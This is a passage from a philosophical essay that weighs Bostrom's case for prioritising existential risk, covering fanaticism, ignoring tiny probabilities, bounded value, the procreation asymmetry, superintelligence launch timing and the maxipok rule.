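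His best argument concerns facts that our choices cannot affect. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving an enormous number, and you think the gamble is no better, however large the number. You also care about the total value of the world, including whatever happened in the Indus Valley more than 3,000 years ago. You know little about that, so you are uncertain about the total.

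For any target total, saving one life makes the difference only if everything else falls short by no more than one life. The long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of making up almost any shortfall. If your uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, the long shot gives you a better chance of reaching every target. Wilkinson shows that this happens with a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, if its scale is at least v/p, here a million lives. An option that is more likely to reach every target is surely better, so you must now prefer the long shot.

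But if you spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly how good or bad life there was, the past would add the same fixed amount to both options, and you would again think the long shot no better. So you would have to prefer the long shot now, even though you already know that the full facts, whatever they are, would change your mind. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

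This objection is powerful, but fanatics have a similar problem. Before the draw, they consider two St Petersburg tickets equally good, but they know that once they learn what the first one pays, they will prefer the second, whatever the amount. If it is irrational to make a judgement that you know you would reverse on learning more, this counts against fanatics too.

Beckstead and Thomas also give an argument that applies even to people who are fairly sure fanaticism is false. Some philosophers think we should treat uncertainty about moral theories like any other uncertainty, and maximize a sum of the values the theories assign, weighted by how much we believe each theory. If any theory in the sum puts no limit on value, the sum has no limit either, however little weight that theory gets. One fanatical theory that we barely believe would then make all our choices fanatical. Beckstead and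 Thomas say we could take this as a reason to handle moral uncertainty in some other way, which seems the more natural response.

### Ignoring very small chances

The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks we should treat sufficiently improbable outcomes as if they could not happen. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter in 1714.

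One common argument for maximizing expected value is that it works well over many repeated choices. Wilkinson reports Monton's reply that we each live only once, and not for very long. If you gave up a sure good a thousand times in your life, each time for a one-in-a-billion chance of something wonderful, you would have about one chance in a million of winning even once.

Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when only your own life is at stake, but argues that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all take such chances, some will win. Zhao similarly argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want us to maximize expected value consistently over a larger series of decisions.

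This works for one-in-a-billion chances, since 8 billion people taking a thousand such chances each could expect about 8,000 successes. It does not work for Bostrom's smallest numbers, because the same number of attempts at odds of 10⁻²² would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing even one success. The attempts would also not be independent, since they would all fail if the universe cannot support 10⁵² lives. Wilkinson suggests in a footnote that the world may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but few people would want to justify a research grant on that basis.

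One difficulty for Monton's proposal is deciding what counts as a single outcome. Suppose you draw one of 10³⁰ raffle tickets, each of which wins a slightly different house. You are certain to win a house, but your chance of winning any particular one is tiny. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, none of which we should ignore.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair in which we rank the outcomes from worst to best and use the extremes only to break ties. An outcome is extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below some threshold. Winning a house would then count. But it is hard to believe that any threshold could matter as much as this one would. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that fell just below it would be no better than a chance of creating one that fell just above it, even if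 the two probabilities differed by a few trillionths of a per cent.

### A limit on value

If there is a limit to how much value additional lives can add, we can keep expected value and still avoid fanaticism. As a simple illustration, let the value of n good lives be

n/(n + K), where K is a trillion

The value rises almost in proportion to n at first, but it never reaches 1.

| Option | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
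|---|---|---|---|
| Save a billion lives | Certain | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Cut existential risk by one percentage point, with 10¹⁶ lives at stake | 1 in 100 | Almost 1 | 0.01 |
| Cut it by 10⁻²⁰, with a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵² lives are at stake | 10⁻²² | Almost 1 | 10⁻²² |

Under the formula, the large cut in risk is still worth ten times as much as saving a billion lives, while the tiny cut is worth practically nothing. Many people would want this result. The formula also makes a future of 10¹⁶ lives nearly as good as one of 10⁵², which would suit anyone who simply sorts futures into good and bad.

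But the value of helping people now depends on how many others exist. If 100 trillion happy people lived long ago in other galaxies, the world would already be close to the limit, and saving a billion lives would be worth about 10,000 times less. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could be trivial for this reason.

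A limit on value also leads to very cautious choices. Suppose ten billion years of happy life is already close to the limit, and a fair coin will give you that life if it lands heads or an hour of misery if it lands tails. If you could raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years by accepting one more second of misery on tails, a low enough limit implies that you should refuse.

A limit also doesn't rule out every strange long shot. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, historians in a utopia cannot quite rule out that their ancestors faked the records to hide a terrible past. If the records are true, the world is already nearly as good as it can be, so an act that helps a few people only if the records are fake may be better than one that helps everyone alive only if they are true.

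Distant populations also weaken this solution, because they restore much of the importance of scale. In the illustration above, counting the 100 trillion people elsewhere reduces the value of both options, but it reduces the value of saving a billion lives far more. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point goes from being worth ten times as much as saving a billion lives to 1,000 times as much. With no limit on value, it would be worth 100,000 times as much.

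Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove related results in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* for a range of theories on which the value of a world is not a simple sum. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average wellbeing, is the easiest to follow. Suppose there are 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. Raising everyone brings the average to 2, and no number of new people can bring it above 1.5. But if there are also 10¹⁵ people elsewhere with a wellbeing of 1, whom we cannot affect, helping the 10 billion raises the average by only 0.00001, while creating a trillion new people raises it by about 0.0005, about fifty times as much.

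The real background population includes past people, animals and perhaps aliens, and Tarsney and Thomas argue that it is at least much larger than the present human population. Someone who rejects the total view may therefore still have to care about the size of the future. For average utilitarians, however, a vast number of future people would make the world worse if they were worse off than the background population's average. Even a large background does not justify every gamble on a tiny probability. In the illustration where K is a trillion, the background would have to contain about 10³¹ lives before Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk could compete with saving a billion people.

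### One person's share

Even if society could greatly reduce existential risk, each person's contribution would be small. Suppose a trillion dollars would lower the risk by one percentage point, with each dollar lowering it equally. A donor who gave $1,000 would have one chance in 100 billion of preventing a catastrophe. Someone who ignored chances below one in a billion would see no reason to give. If a billion donors reasoned this way, they would together give up a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing the catastrophe.

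The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that the case for working on causes like these is not fundamentally different from that for voting, which few people would compare to a mugging. According to a forum post titled *Summary*, Petra Kosonen argues that the far future can remain important even if we discount small probabilities.

A sceptic can answer that acting on small chances seems reasonable in everyday life only because the chances add up. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, another forum post, discusses an argument by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who point out that we wear seatbelts even though a single drive is very unlikely to kill us. The post replies that the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and that we wear a seatbelt on each drive as part of a general policy of reducing that risk. It does not follow that we should make sacrifices for any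 one-in-a-million chance of a large enough benefit.

Thinking about policies supports the donor's decision to give in the example, as long as enough other people contribute. A billion small donations would have an appreciable chance of preventing a catastrophe, whereas a policy of paying every mugger who claimed magical powers would almost certainly achieve nothing. A researcher working on a recognized danger alongside many others is in much the same position as the donor. But someone whose project would lower existential risk by 10⁻²⁰, and who isn't part of a larger effort with better odds, can't justify the project by comparing it to voting or wearing a seatbelt.

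### How much weight can speculation bear?

In *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) questions the evidence for Bostrom's argument more than the odds. Holden Karnofsky was then at the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He broadly accepts that most of the good we do may come from our effects on future generations, and he sees no obvious flaw in Bostrom's 2003 claim that the possible size of the future outweighs everything else. But he gives this claim only limited weight because it depends on specific predictions about the distant future that seem to rest on little more than speculation. He does not consider the argument "robust" and thinks it would be irrational to let it dominate his decisions.

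Bostrom could reply that he has already allowed for this by giving the 10⁵² figure only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. But the 1 per cent is also a guess, and the figure is so large that almost any allowance for doubt would leave the conclusion unchanged. Karnofsky won't accept a conclusion just because a speculative number is so large. He doesn't offer a precise alternative, and his doubts would not help with the devil's tickets, where we know the probabilities exactly. In real decisions, though, we hardly ever know that a chance is 10⁻²⁰ and not zero.

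Karnofsky also thinks that, even if the argument were sound, it would be reasonable to make a smaller difference that we can be confident is good when we have no convincing way to make an enormous one. He believes that people who took clear opportunities to do something useful, such as developing the steam engine, have a far better record of improving the long-term future than people who acted on uncertain theories about it. This record may be a poor guide to existential risk because, as Bostrom notes, there were arguably no significant existential risks that humans could influence before 1945. Karnofsky nevertheless thought that reducing global catastrophic risks was a promising area for philanthropy, partly because other donors seemed to give many of them little attention.

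## Does the case depend on valuing people who may never exist?

If creating happy people has no value, the 10¹⁶ future lives drop out of Bostrom's calculation, leaving only the harm that a catastrophe would do to people who are alive or will exist anyway. A trillion dollars spent on existential risk would then have to lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points to do as much for the 8 billion people now alive as the same money given to a charity that saves 200 lives per million dollars. With all future lives included, a reduction of two millionths of a percentage point would be enough to match the charity.

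Someone who puts this century's risk at 10 to 20 per cent may well believe that a trillion dollars could lower it by 2.5 percentage points. Reducing existential risk would still be a very good cause, but it would have to be weighed against medicine and poverty relief in the usual way. A sceptic who put the total risk at 1 per cent could not justify spending the trillion dollars on these grounds, even if it removed all the risk.

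Extinction might also harm nobody. *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (Frick, 2014) discusses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who imagines a drug that would make everyone alive infertile but blissfully happy. If only the wellbeing of existing people counts, we should take the drug and let humanity end with the youngest generation. Glover and many others think this would be wrong.

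### Making happy people

The view that new happy lives add no value nevertheless has wide intuitive support. You would have a strong moral reason not to have a child who would live in constant agony, but few people think that a child's future happiness gives you a moral reason to have it. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry, which Jan Narveson first discussed in 1967. Frick quotes John Broome, who points out that when we value safer roads, we count the people they save but ignore their descendants, whose combined wellbeing would usually be far greater. Broome argued against the intuition for almost fifteen years and admits that he still feels it strongly.

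The asymmetry is hard to explain, because if a life's misery counts against creating it, we would expect its happiness to count in favour. Frick thinks wellbeing matters because people matter, and that total utilitarians get this backwards when they value people for contributing wellbeing to the world. In his view, people matter because of properties they have, such as being able to choose their own ends, and someone who never exists has no properties. If we don't create a happy person, there is nobody whose lack of happiness we should regret, so we had no moral reason to create that person just for the sake of a happy life.

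To explain why misery is different, Frick compares having a child to making a promise. Knowing that you can't keep a promise is a reason not to make it, but being able to keep it is no reason to make it. Similarly, lacking an oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Mount Everest, but having one is not in itself a reason to go. Frick's principle is that we have a reason to make sure that, if we create a person, that person's life is worth living. Creating someone miserable violates this principle, while creating someone happy and creating nobody both comply with it.

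If Frick is right, the happiness of 10¹⁶ possible people is no reason to make sure they exist. Their wellbeing would still matter if they were going to exist. For example, if there will be people in the year 3000, we have a reason to leave them a world where they can live well.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find this account more plausible than earlier ones, but argue that it relies on a further asymmetry that Frick leaves unexplained. The difficulty appears when we apply his reasoning to misery. If we decide not to have a child who would suffer, that child has no properties either, so we seem to have spared nobody. Frick can answer that our reason comes from the outcome in which the child exists and suffers. But he then has to explain why a reason to create a happy child can't come from the outcome in which the child exists and enjoys life.

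Frick argues separately that we have no reason to create people just because their lives would be happy, but Aaron (2022) denies that this follows from the idea that we should help people for their own sake. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Against Conditional Beneficence*, says Frick confuses two distinctions between kinds of reason. A total utilitarian can agree that people matter for their own sake and add that this is why it would be good for more of them to exist.

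These replies weaken Frick's case but don't show that happy lives add value. Frick does not claim to have a conclusive argument either, and his view has the advantage of helping to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. It seems reasonable to be quite unsure which side is right.

### What people now alive stand to lose

Bostrom suggested in 2013 that the long-term future might be astronomically important even on a person-affecting view. With mature technology, people could have potentially unlimited lifespans, as minds running on computers or in bodies that medicine could keep repairing. How long they lived would depend on the resources they controlled. If the 8 billion people now alive shared the 10⁵⁴ years of life in his computer estimate, each would get about 10⁴⁴ years.

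But people alive today can benefit only if they live long enough to reach that technology. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom could treat a delay as trivial because later generations would still enjoy nearly all of the future, but many people now alive would die during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, so a year's delay would deprive some 62 million people of the chance to benefit.

Bostrom works out the consequences for one technology in a working paper about when to launch superintelligence, artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. A successful launch would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, and the alternative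 is never to launch, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

Waiting may be better than launching at once, because researchers could use the time to make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk falls by a fixed share each year while people continue to die. His formula implies that we should launch once the risk has fallen to

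(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's annual death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and the answer is 18.6 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, this takes about nine years.

The total view gives a very different answer. The table applies the same assumptions about safety work, first to people now alive and then to everyone who might live over the next billion years. The middle row adds the assumptions that something else has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of destroying humanity before the launch, and that a successful launch ends that danger.

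| Whose lives count | How long to wait | Risk accepted at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 9 years | 19% |
| All future people, with other existential risks | 38 years | 0.9% |
| All future people, with no other existential risks | 170 years | 1 in 100 million |

Giving existing people much longer lives hardly changes the first row. If a successful launch made everyone immortal, m₁ would be zero and the acceptable risk would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. Bostrom's point about very long lives implies that extinction would be astronomically bad for people now alive, but so would dying of old age just before the technology arrives. His point therefore doesn't restore his earlier conclusion that safety matters far more than speed.

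In Bostrom's analysis, discounting later years of life initially favours a longer wait, as does risk aversion, while giving priority to the old, sick and poor favours a shorter one. He expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so in many of his models the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

Bostrom has not abandoned his 2013 view. In his preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he left the impersonal analysis for future work, and that finding the best timeline overall would require weighing other important considerations. He also says the paper's analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument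 for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The paper shows how much of Bostrom's earlier caution came from counting future people. But life expectancy measures only part of what people alive today care about, since many want humanity to continue after they die.

### Loyalty, preference and inheritance

Bostrom also gives reasons to prevent existential catastrophe that don't require adding up the value of future lives. These reasons give good support to the claim that prevention is important, but much less to the claim that it is the dominant priority.

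Robert Adams thinks we owe loyalty to a shared project that includes the pursuit of a more just society, science, art, particular cultural traditions, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Allowing permanent stagnation would betray this project, as allowing extinction would, because it would drastically limit what the project could become. But loyalty does not obviously grow with the number of people who might take part. Few would say that a project lasting a billion years deserves a million times as much loyalty as one lasting a thousand. *Unfinished Business* develops a related idea from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, that extinction any time soon would leave important business undone. This reason to avoid extinction would presumably no longer apply once humanity had finished that business.

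An existential catastrophe would also frustrate many strong preferences. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* presents the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's thesis that humanity's survival matters to us more than we tend to suppose. Cancer research, for example, would lose much of its point if there would soon be no patients. Frick replies that this kind of concern fades a few generations after our deaths, so it gives us little reason to prevent an asteroid strike thousands of years from now. People's preferences about humanity's survival also compete with those about their own health and families.

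If informed democratic deliberation should decide policy, then existential risk should get whatever priority the public gives it. Bostrom expects the public to favour reducing it even if nobody represented future generations. But people might want more protection than they have now and still want to spend most of their money on other things.

A custodial duty to our ancestors has similar limits. We expect custodians not to wreck an inheritance and to take reasonable care of it, but not normally to give up all their other aims to make it slightly safer.

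Bostrom suggests that God might be displeased if we destroyed his masterpiece through hubris or neglect. Some believers might welcome a catastrophe that God sent as a just punishment. Bostrom answers that mortals could hardly thwart God, so these believers have no reason to hold back from preventing other disasters. Even if a believer thinks destroying humanity is absolutely forbidden, it does not follow that lowering a natural risk by one in a million should take precedence over feeding the hungry.

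Bostrom also appeals to our judgements about smaller disasters. We have a stronger reason to prevent a catastrophe that kills more people, so we should have an even stronger one to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone. This reasoning accounts for 8 billion deaths, but treating extinction as worse than that means also counting people who would never exist.

James Lenman, whom Bostrom cites as a dissenter, argues that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon. Some generation must be the last, and he sees no impersonal reason to prefer a later one. Frick recounts Lenman's comparison with white rhinos. If it would not be better to have as many of them as possible at one time, Lenman asks, why would it be better to have more of them spread over a longer time? He also doubts that human history has a natural shape, as an individual life does, that an early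 end could cut short.

Total utilitarians can answer that larger populations of happy beings are better in both cases. Gregory Kavka accepts this, and thinks it would be better for God to create two happy planets than one. Frick wants to care about survival without adding up the value of future lives. He argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something valuable in this way is often to preserve it without trying to multiply it. Someone can want an endangered culture to survive without wanting it to have as many members as possible.

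I find this answer to Lenman's rhinos convincing, but it leaves open how much survival is worth. James Fanciullo argues in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024) that views adding a special value for humanity's existence inevitably face conflicts. Frick allows that our reason to continue would give way if future lives were not worth living. To show that preserving humanity should come before saving a billion people now, he would need a way to compare the two.

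### Keeping our options open

Bostrom's argument from moral uncertainty applies even if none of these views is clearly right. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other effects that matter. If we are unsure whether biodiversity has value in itself, but sure that losing it would not be good, we have a reason to prevent the loss. The same reasoning favours creating happy people if we are sure their existence would be either good or neutral.

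The strength of that reason depends on how we handle moral uncertainty. If we give the total view a 1 per cent chance of being true and multiply the value it assigns by that chance, a 10⁻⁸ cut in existential risk is worth a million lives, compared with 80 if we count only people now alive. But Beckstead and Thomas warn that this method lets a theory we barely believe determine our decisions.

Bostrom's own argument, that our descendants should be able to work out what is valuable and act on it, does not rely on that multiplication. He wants humanity to reach a state with four features:

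- far greater intelligence, knowledge and judgement;
- far greater ability to coordinate globally;
- far more technology and physical resources;
- values that the journey has not corrupted, and has preferably improved.

Coordination and resources give humanity more options, knowledge helps people predict what each option would bring, and good values make people more likely to choose well. An existential catastrophe would prevent humanity from reaching a state in which it has all of these.

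More of any one feature is not necessarily better. New technology, for example, could give many people immense destructive power before anyone could control it. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair, burning fuel that will soon run out. A rocket can stand on the launch pad or coast through space for a long time, but it can't stay in midair. If it used just enough fuel to hover, it would stay up longer and then crash. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom concludes that humanity should seek a sustainable trajectory, a path likely to lead safely to technological maturity, even if no stage along the way could last.

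The analogy gives us a goal but doesn't show how much thrust to use. The rocket's engineers can calculate how much fuel it needs, but Bostrom says the problem of minimizing existential risk has no known solution. Someone who thinks humanity is still on the launch pad could accept the analogy and recommend waiting.

A further problem is that future people might choose badly. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good future 100 and a bad future −100, and that the bad future has a 60 per cent chance if nobody intervenes. Survival then has an expected value of −20. If our descendants could recognize a bad future and quietly end it, doing so in a third of such cases would raise the expected value to 0. But they might also end good futures by mistake. If they ended a quarter of the good futures, they would have to end half of the bad ones for the expected value to reach 0.

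Bostrom anticipates part of this problem. In a note, he says that humanity should ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia" in case long deliberation shows that a quick end would be best, which he considers fairly unlikely. He warns that these means might help only if people first became wise enough not to use them by mistake. He also imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they could choose a future that seemed ideal but was dismal, which Bostrom counts as an existential risk.

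But whatever makes the future bad may also stop people from correcting it. A regime that profited from its subjects' suffering would be unlikely to conclude that it should end. Our descendants are most likely to use the option well if things are already going well, which is when they need it least.

The argument from option value can therefore hold even if people might choose badly, but only as an argument for reaching the whole state that Bostrom describes, including uncorrupted values. It gives little support to keeping humanity alive regardless of the conditions. If the only way to prevent extinction were to give a tyrant permanent power, future people would have hardly any options.

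### Futures worse than extinction

Bostrom assumes that future lives will usually have significant positive value. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that even Parfit wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good. David Benatar argues that it would be better if there were no more conscious life, and Todd May thinks our treatment of animals is a reason to take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. Mogensen also discusses digital minds, which people could copy easily and might treat mainly as tools. Such minds could make the future extremely good or extremely bad.

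The size of the future makes the possibility of a very bad one more serious. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 90 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of leading to one worth −1,000. The expected value of survival is then 90 − 100 = −10, so extinction would be better even though a good future is nine times as likely as a bad one. A defender of Bostrom's argument has to show that very bad futures are much less likely or much less bad than in this example.

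People who accept the procreation asymmetry have an additional problem. If one future life in a thousand were not worth living, 10¹⁶ lives would include 10¹³ that we had reason not to create, and the happiness of all the others would not count in favour of creating them. Frick resists this result by not adding up complaints across people. He discounts each possible child's complaint by the small chance that the child will exist and suffer, then weighs it against the serious burden that a ban on having children would impose on parents. This is a plausible defence of having children today, but it gives less support to costly efforts to make humanity last a billion years. To justify those, Frick would have to rely on the value of humanity itself.

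The total view also does not always favour the futures we would hope for. According to a Queen's University summary, the philosopher Owen Clifton objects that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia. On the total view, a world of 10¹⁶ people with a wellbeing of 1 would be better than a world of 10¹⁴ people with a wellbeing of 50, although many of us would see much less reason to preserve the larger world.

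In 2013 Bostrom set aside futures worse than extinction, except in a note where he suggested "hellish" as a level of severity beyond "crushing". He has said elsewhere that making outcomes of negative value less likely is obviously important, and that the simple concept of existential risk does not capture everything that matters here.

Bostrom's four classes don't distinguish a world of torment from one that merely lacks value. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a policy lowers its probability by one percentage point, with half a point going to a future worth 100 and half a point to one worth −1,000. Under maxipok, the policy is right because it makes an OK outcome half a percentage point more likely. But it makes the world's prospects worse, since the expected value changes by 0.5 − 5 = −4.5.

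## Is avoiding catastrophe the right rule for improving the long-term future?

Bostrom condenses his argument into maxipok, the rule that altruists should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He offers it only as "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". He argues that because unrestricted altruism is rare, we should not spread it over projects that feel good but achieve little.

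### Maxipok, maximin and expected value

The name "maxipok" resembles that of maximin, the older rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom rejects maximin here because we can't eliminate existential risk completely. For example, empty space might have begun collapsing into a lower energy state in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, and the collapse could reach us at any moment. The worst case is therefore always imminent extinction, so following maximin would mean choosing whatever does the most good in that case. Bostrom says this implies that we should all start partying, which he finds tempting but implausible.

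Maximizing expected value is different again, because it takes account of how good an OK outcome would be. Suppose we can choose one of three policies, and that a future worth 50 is still good enough to count as OK:

| Policy | Chance of an OK outcome | Value if OK | Value if catastrophe comes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 90% | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Ambition | 80% | 100 | 0 | 80 |
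| Partying | 70% | 50 | 1 | 35.3 |

We would choose caution under maxipok, ambition if we maximized expected value, and the party under maximin, because the party is the only policy that leaves us anything to enjoy if the catastrophe comes.

Maxipok and expected value always agree in the special case where every OK outcome has the same value, G, and every catastrophe has the same value, B. If the chance of an OK outcome is P, the expected value is B + P × (G − B). We can increase it only by increasing P, which is also the aim of maxipok. The rule becomes less reliable as OK outcomes differ more in value.

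Bostrom's own paper gives a reason to care about such differences. Because the future could be so long, even a small permanent inefficiency adds up to a very large loss. He thinks a temporary fall in welfare might be well worth accepting for "a slightly more efficient long-term realization of humanity's potential". But raising the future's value from 97 to 98 does not make an OK outcome any more likely, so maxipok gives no reason to do it.

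### Beckstead's objection

In May 2013, three months after the paper appeared, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that Bostrom's reasoning supports a broader conclusion than maxipok. He set it out in six steps, which in slightly simpler words are:

1. We should expect humanity's influence on the future to be astronomically large.
2. If it is that large, the future has astronomical expected value.
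3. If the future has that much expected value, nothing matters more than maximizing humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some things we could do would reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are right, the best action depends mainly on how much our options reduce existential risk.
6. So we should choose mainly by looking at existential risk.

Beckstead questions the fifth step. Extinction would clearly be worse than a slight decline in our social norms, but the larger problem isn't always the better one to work on. The choice also depends on how much effort each problem already gets and how much good additional effort would do.

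On Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, a change in norms that made the whole future one millionth better would be worth 10 billion lives. That is a hundred times the value of the 10⁻⁸ cut in existential risk that he uses as an example. We can't work out from these figures which would be easier to achieve.

Beckstead uses "the world's trajectory" to mean the broad course of its wealth, technology, culture and happiness over time. He distinguishes three ways of doing good: providing immediate benefits, such as curing a child's blindness; speeding up development, so that the same things happen sooner; and changing the trajectory itself. Bostrom had argued that the first two matter less than reducing existential risk, but he had not argued that reducing existential risk does more good than other lasting changes.

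Beckstead counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme kind of trajectory change. For convenience, this section uses the term only for lasting improvements that work in other ways. He gives the American constitution as an example. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would soon have done so, but a different group of delegates could easily have written a different constitution, and the one they wrote is now hard to change. This illustrates well how history can depend on particular choices, but we can learn little from a document less than 250 years old about effects that last for millions of years.

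Beckstead would rewrite the last three steps to refer to changing the trajectory in general. The new conclusion is harder to deny, since it includes reducing existential risk as one possibility, but he admits that it is less focused. He also thought it favoured broad efforts such as improving education, science and politics, because small changes for the better are hard to predict. Nobody could have foreseen the effects of Paul's letters on the next two thousand years. But this unpredictability also counts against broad efforts, because if we can't foresee their effects, we can't be confident that the distant ones will be good. Beckstead accepts that estimating the size of those effects is extremely hard.

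### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom replied by e-mail that we can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until we arrive at "do what is best", which is safe but useless. He also pointed out that many trajectory changes already count as existential risks, because becoming permanently stuck in a radically worse state is an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's main point was that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. It is less useful if many equally plausible scenarios differ by degrees. MacAskill and Assadi later quoted this passage in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Bostrom thought extinction was "quite dichotomous", and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time.

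Bostrom also conceded that in some scenarios, humanity's values and ability to cooperate might vary by degrees, and the value of the long-term future might vary with them. He suggested that a promising aim for people with different views would be a civilization that we could trust to settle moral questions well where they have answers, and to find compromises where they don't. He also denied that maxipok favours direct methods such as asteroid defence, since better education might turn out to be the best way to reduce existential risk. Maxipok is therefore compatible with Beckstead's case for broad efforts, but not with his objection to the fifth step.

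Beckstead agreed that much depends on whether civilizations that survive long enough end up close to the best possible outcome. He added that unless we can be highly confident that they do, the size of the future does not show that reducing existential risk matters more than improving the future in other ways. This seems right. In his reply, Bostrom gives a condition under which maxipok works well but only briefly suggests why that condition might hold.

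### Splitting an action's value in two

MacAskill and Assadi turn this disagreement into a formula. They compare an action x with a baseline b in which we simply waste the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Measured from a catastrophe worth nothing, the action's overall impact is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

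The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making a future without catastrophe better or worse.

They use the formula to argue that maxipok can be harmful. Suppose new biological weapons would let small terrorist groups kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would reduce this to zero. But it would also permanently lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times. If the future without such a government is worth 1 when humanity survives, then

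- existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The world government lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, so its overall impact is −0.04. Someone who followed maxipok would still have to support it, since it makes an OK outcome more likely. In general, giving up a fraction d of the future's value to remove a risk r is worthwhile only if r is greater than d, so in this example the risk would have to exceed 5 per cent.

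The example refutes maxipok as a strict rule, but it depends on the danger passing by itself. Without a world government, if the risk stayed at 1 per cent per century, the cumulative risk would pass 5 per cent during the sixth century. A government that ended the danger for good would then be the better choice even by MacAskill and Assadi's reckoning, provided nearly all of the future's value lay after that.

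For their main argument, MacAskill and Assadi define maxipok more precisely as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall is also close to the best in its existential impact. "Nearly the best" might mean achieving 90 per cent of the greatest possible impact, and "close to the best" might mean 88 per cent. This version of maxipok is false if the best action in one of these decisions would work mainly by improving a future in which humanity survives anyway.

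### Do surviving societies converge?

Maxipok in this form follows from three claims. The first, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, is that whatever we do, possible futures cluster into near-worthless and very good ones, with little in between. The other two, which they don't dispute, are that we can meaningfully change the probability of ending up in the bad cluster, and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters.

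Those differences would have to be very small. If good futures were worth between 98 and 100, moving from the bottom of the range to the top would do as much good as cutting existential risk by about two percentage points, which would be an extraordinary achievement. So maxipok holds only if the futures within each cluster are extremely close in value, or if there is some reason to think that moving within a cluster is much harder than moving between clusters.

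At first sight Dichotomy looks false, because a permanent world dictator might create anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi nevertheless take three defences of it seriously. The first is that perhaps any society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value will go on to achieve 90 per cent. Bostrom hinted at this when he said that good civilizations might approach the optimal course.

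One argument for this kind of convergence comes from economics. As people get richer, another unit of spending on themselves adds less and less to their satisfaction, while spending on doing good may keep its appeal. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

ln x + y/1,000,000

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. An extra unit spent on themselves adds 1/x, so they stop when x reaches a million. With a fortune of 100,000 they would give nothing away, but with a trillion they would give away all but a millionth of it. If future people are rich enough, even a weak wish to do good could decide how they use nearly everything they own.

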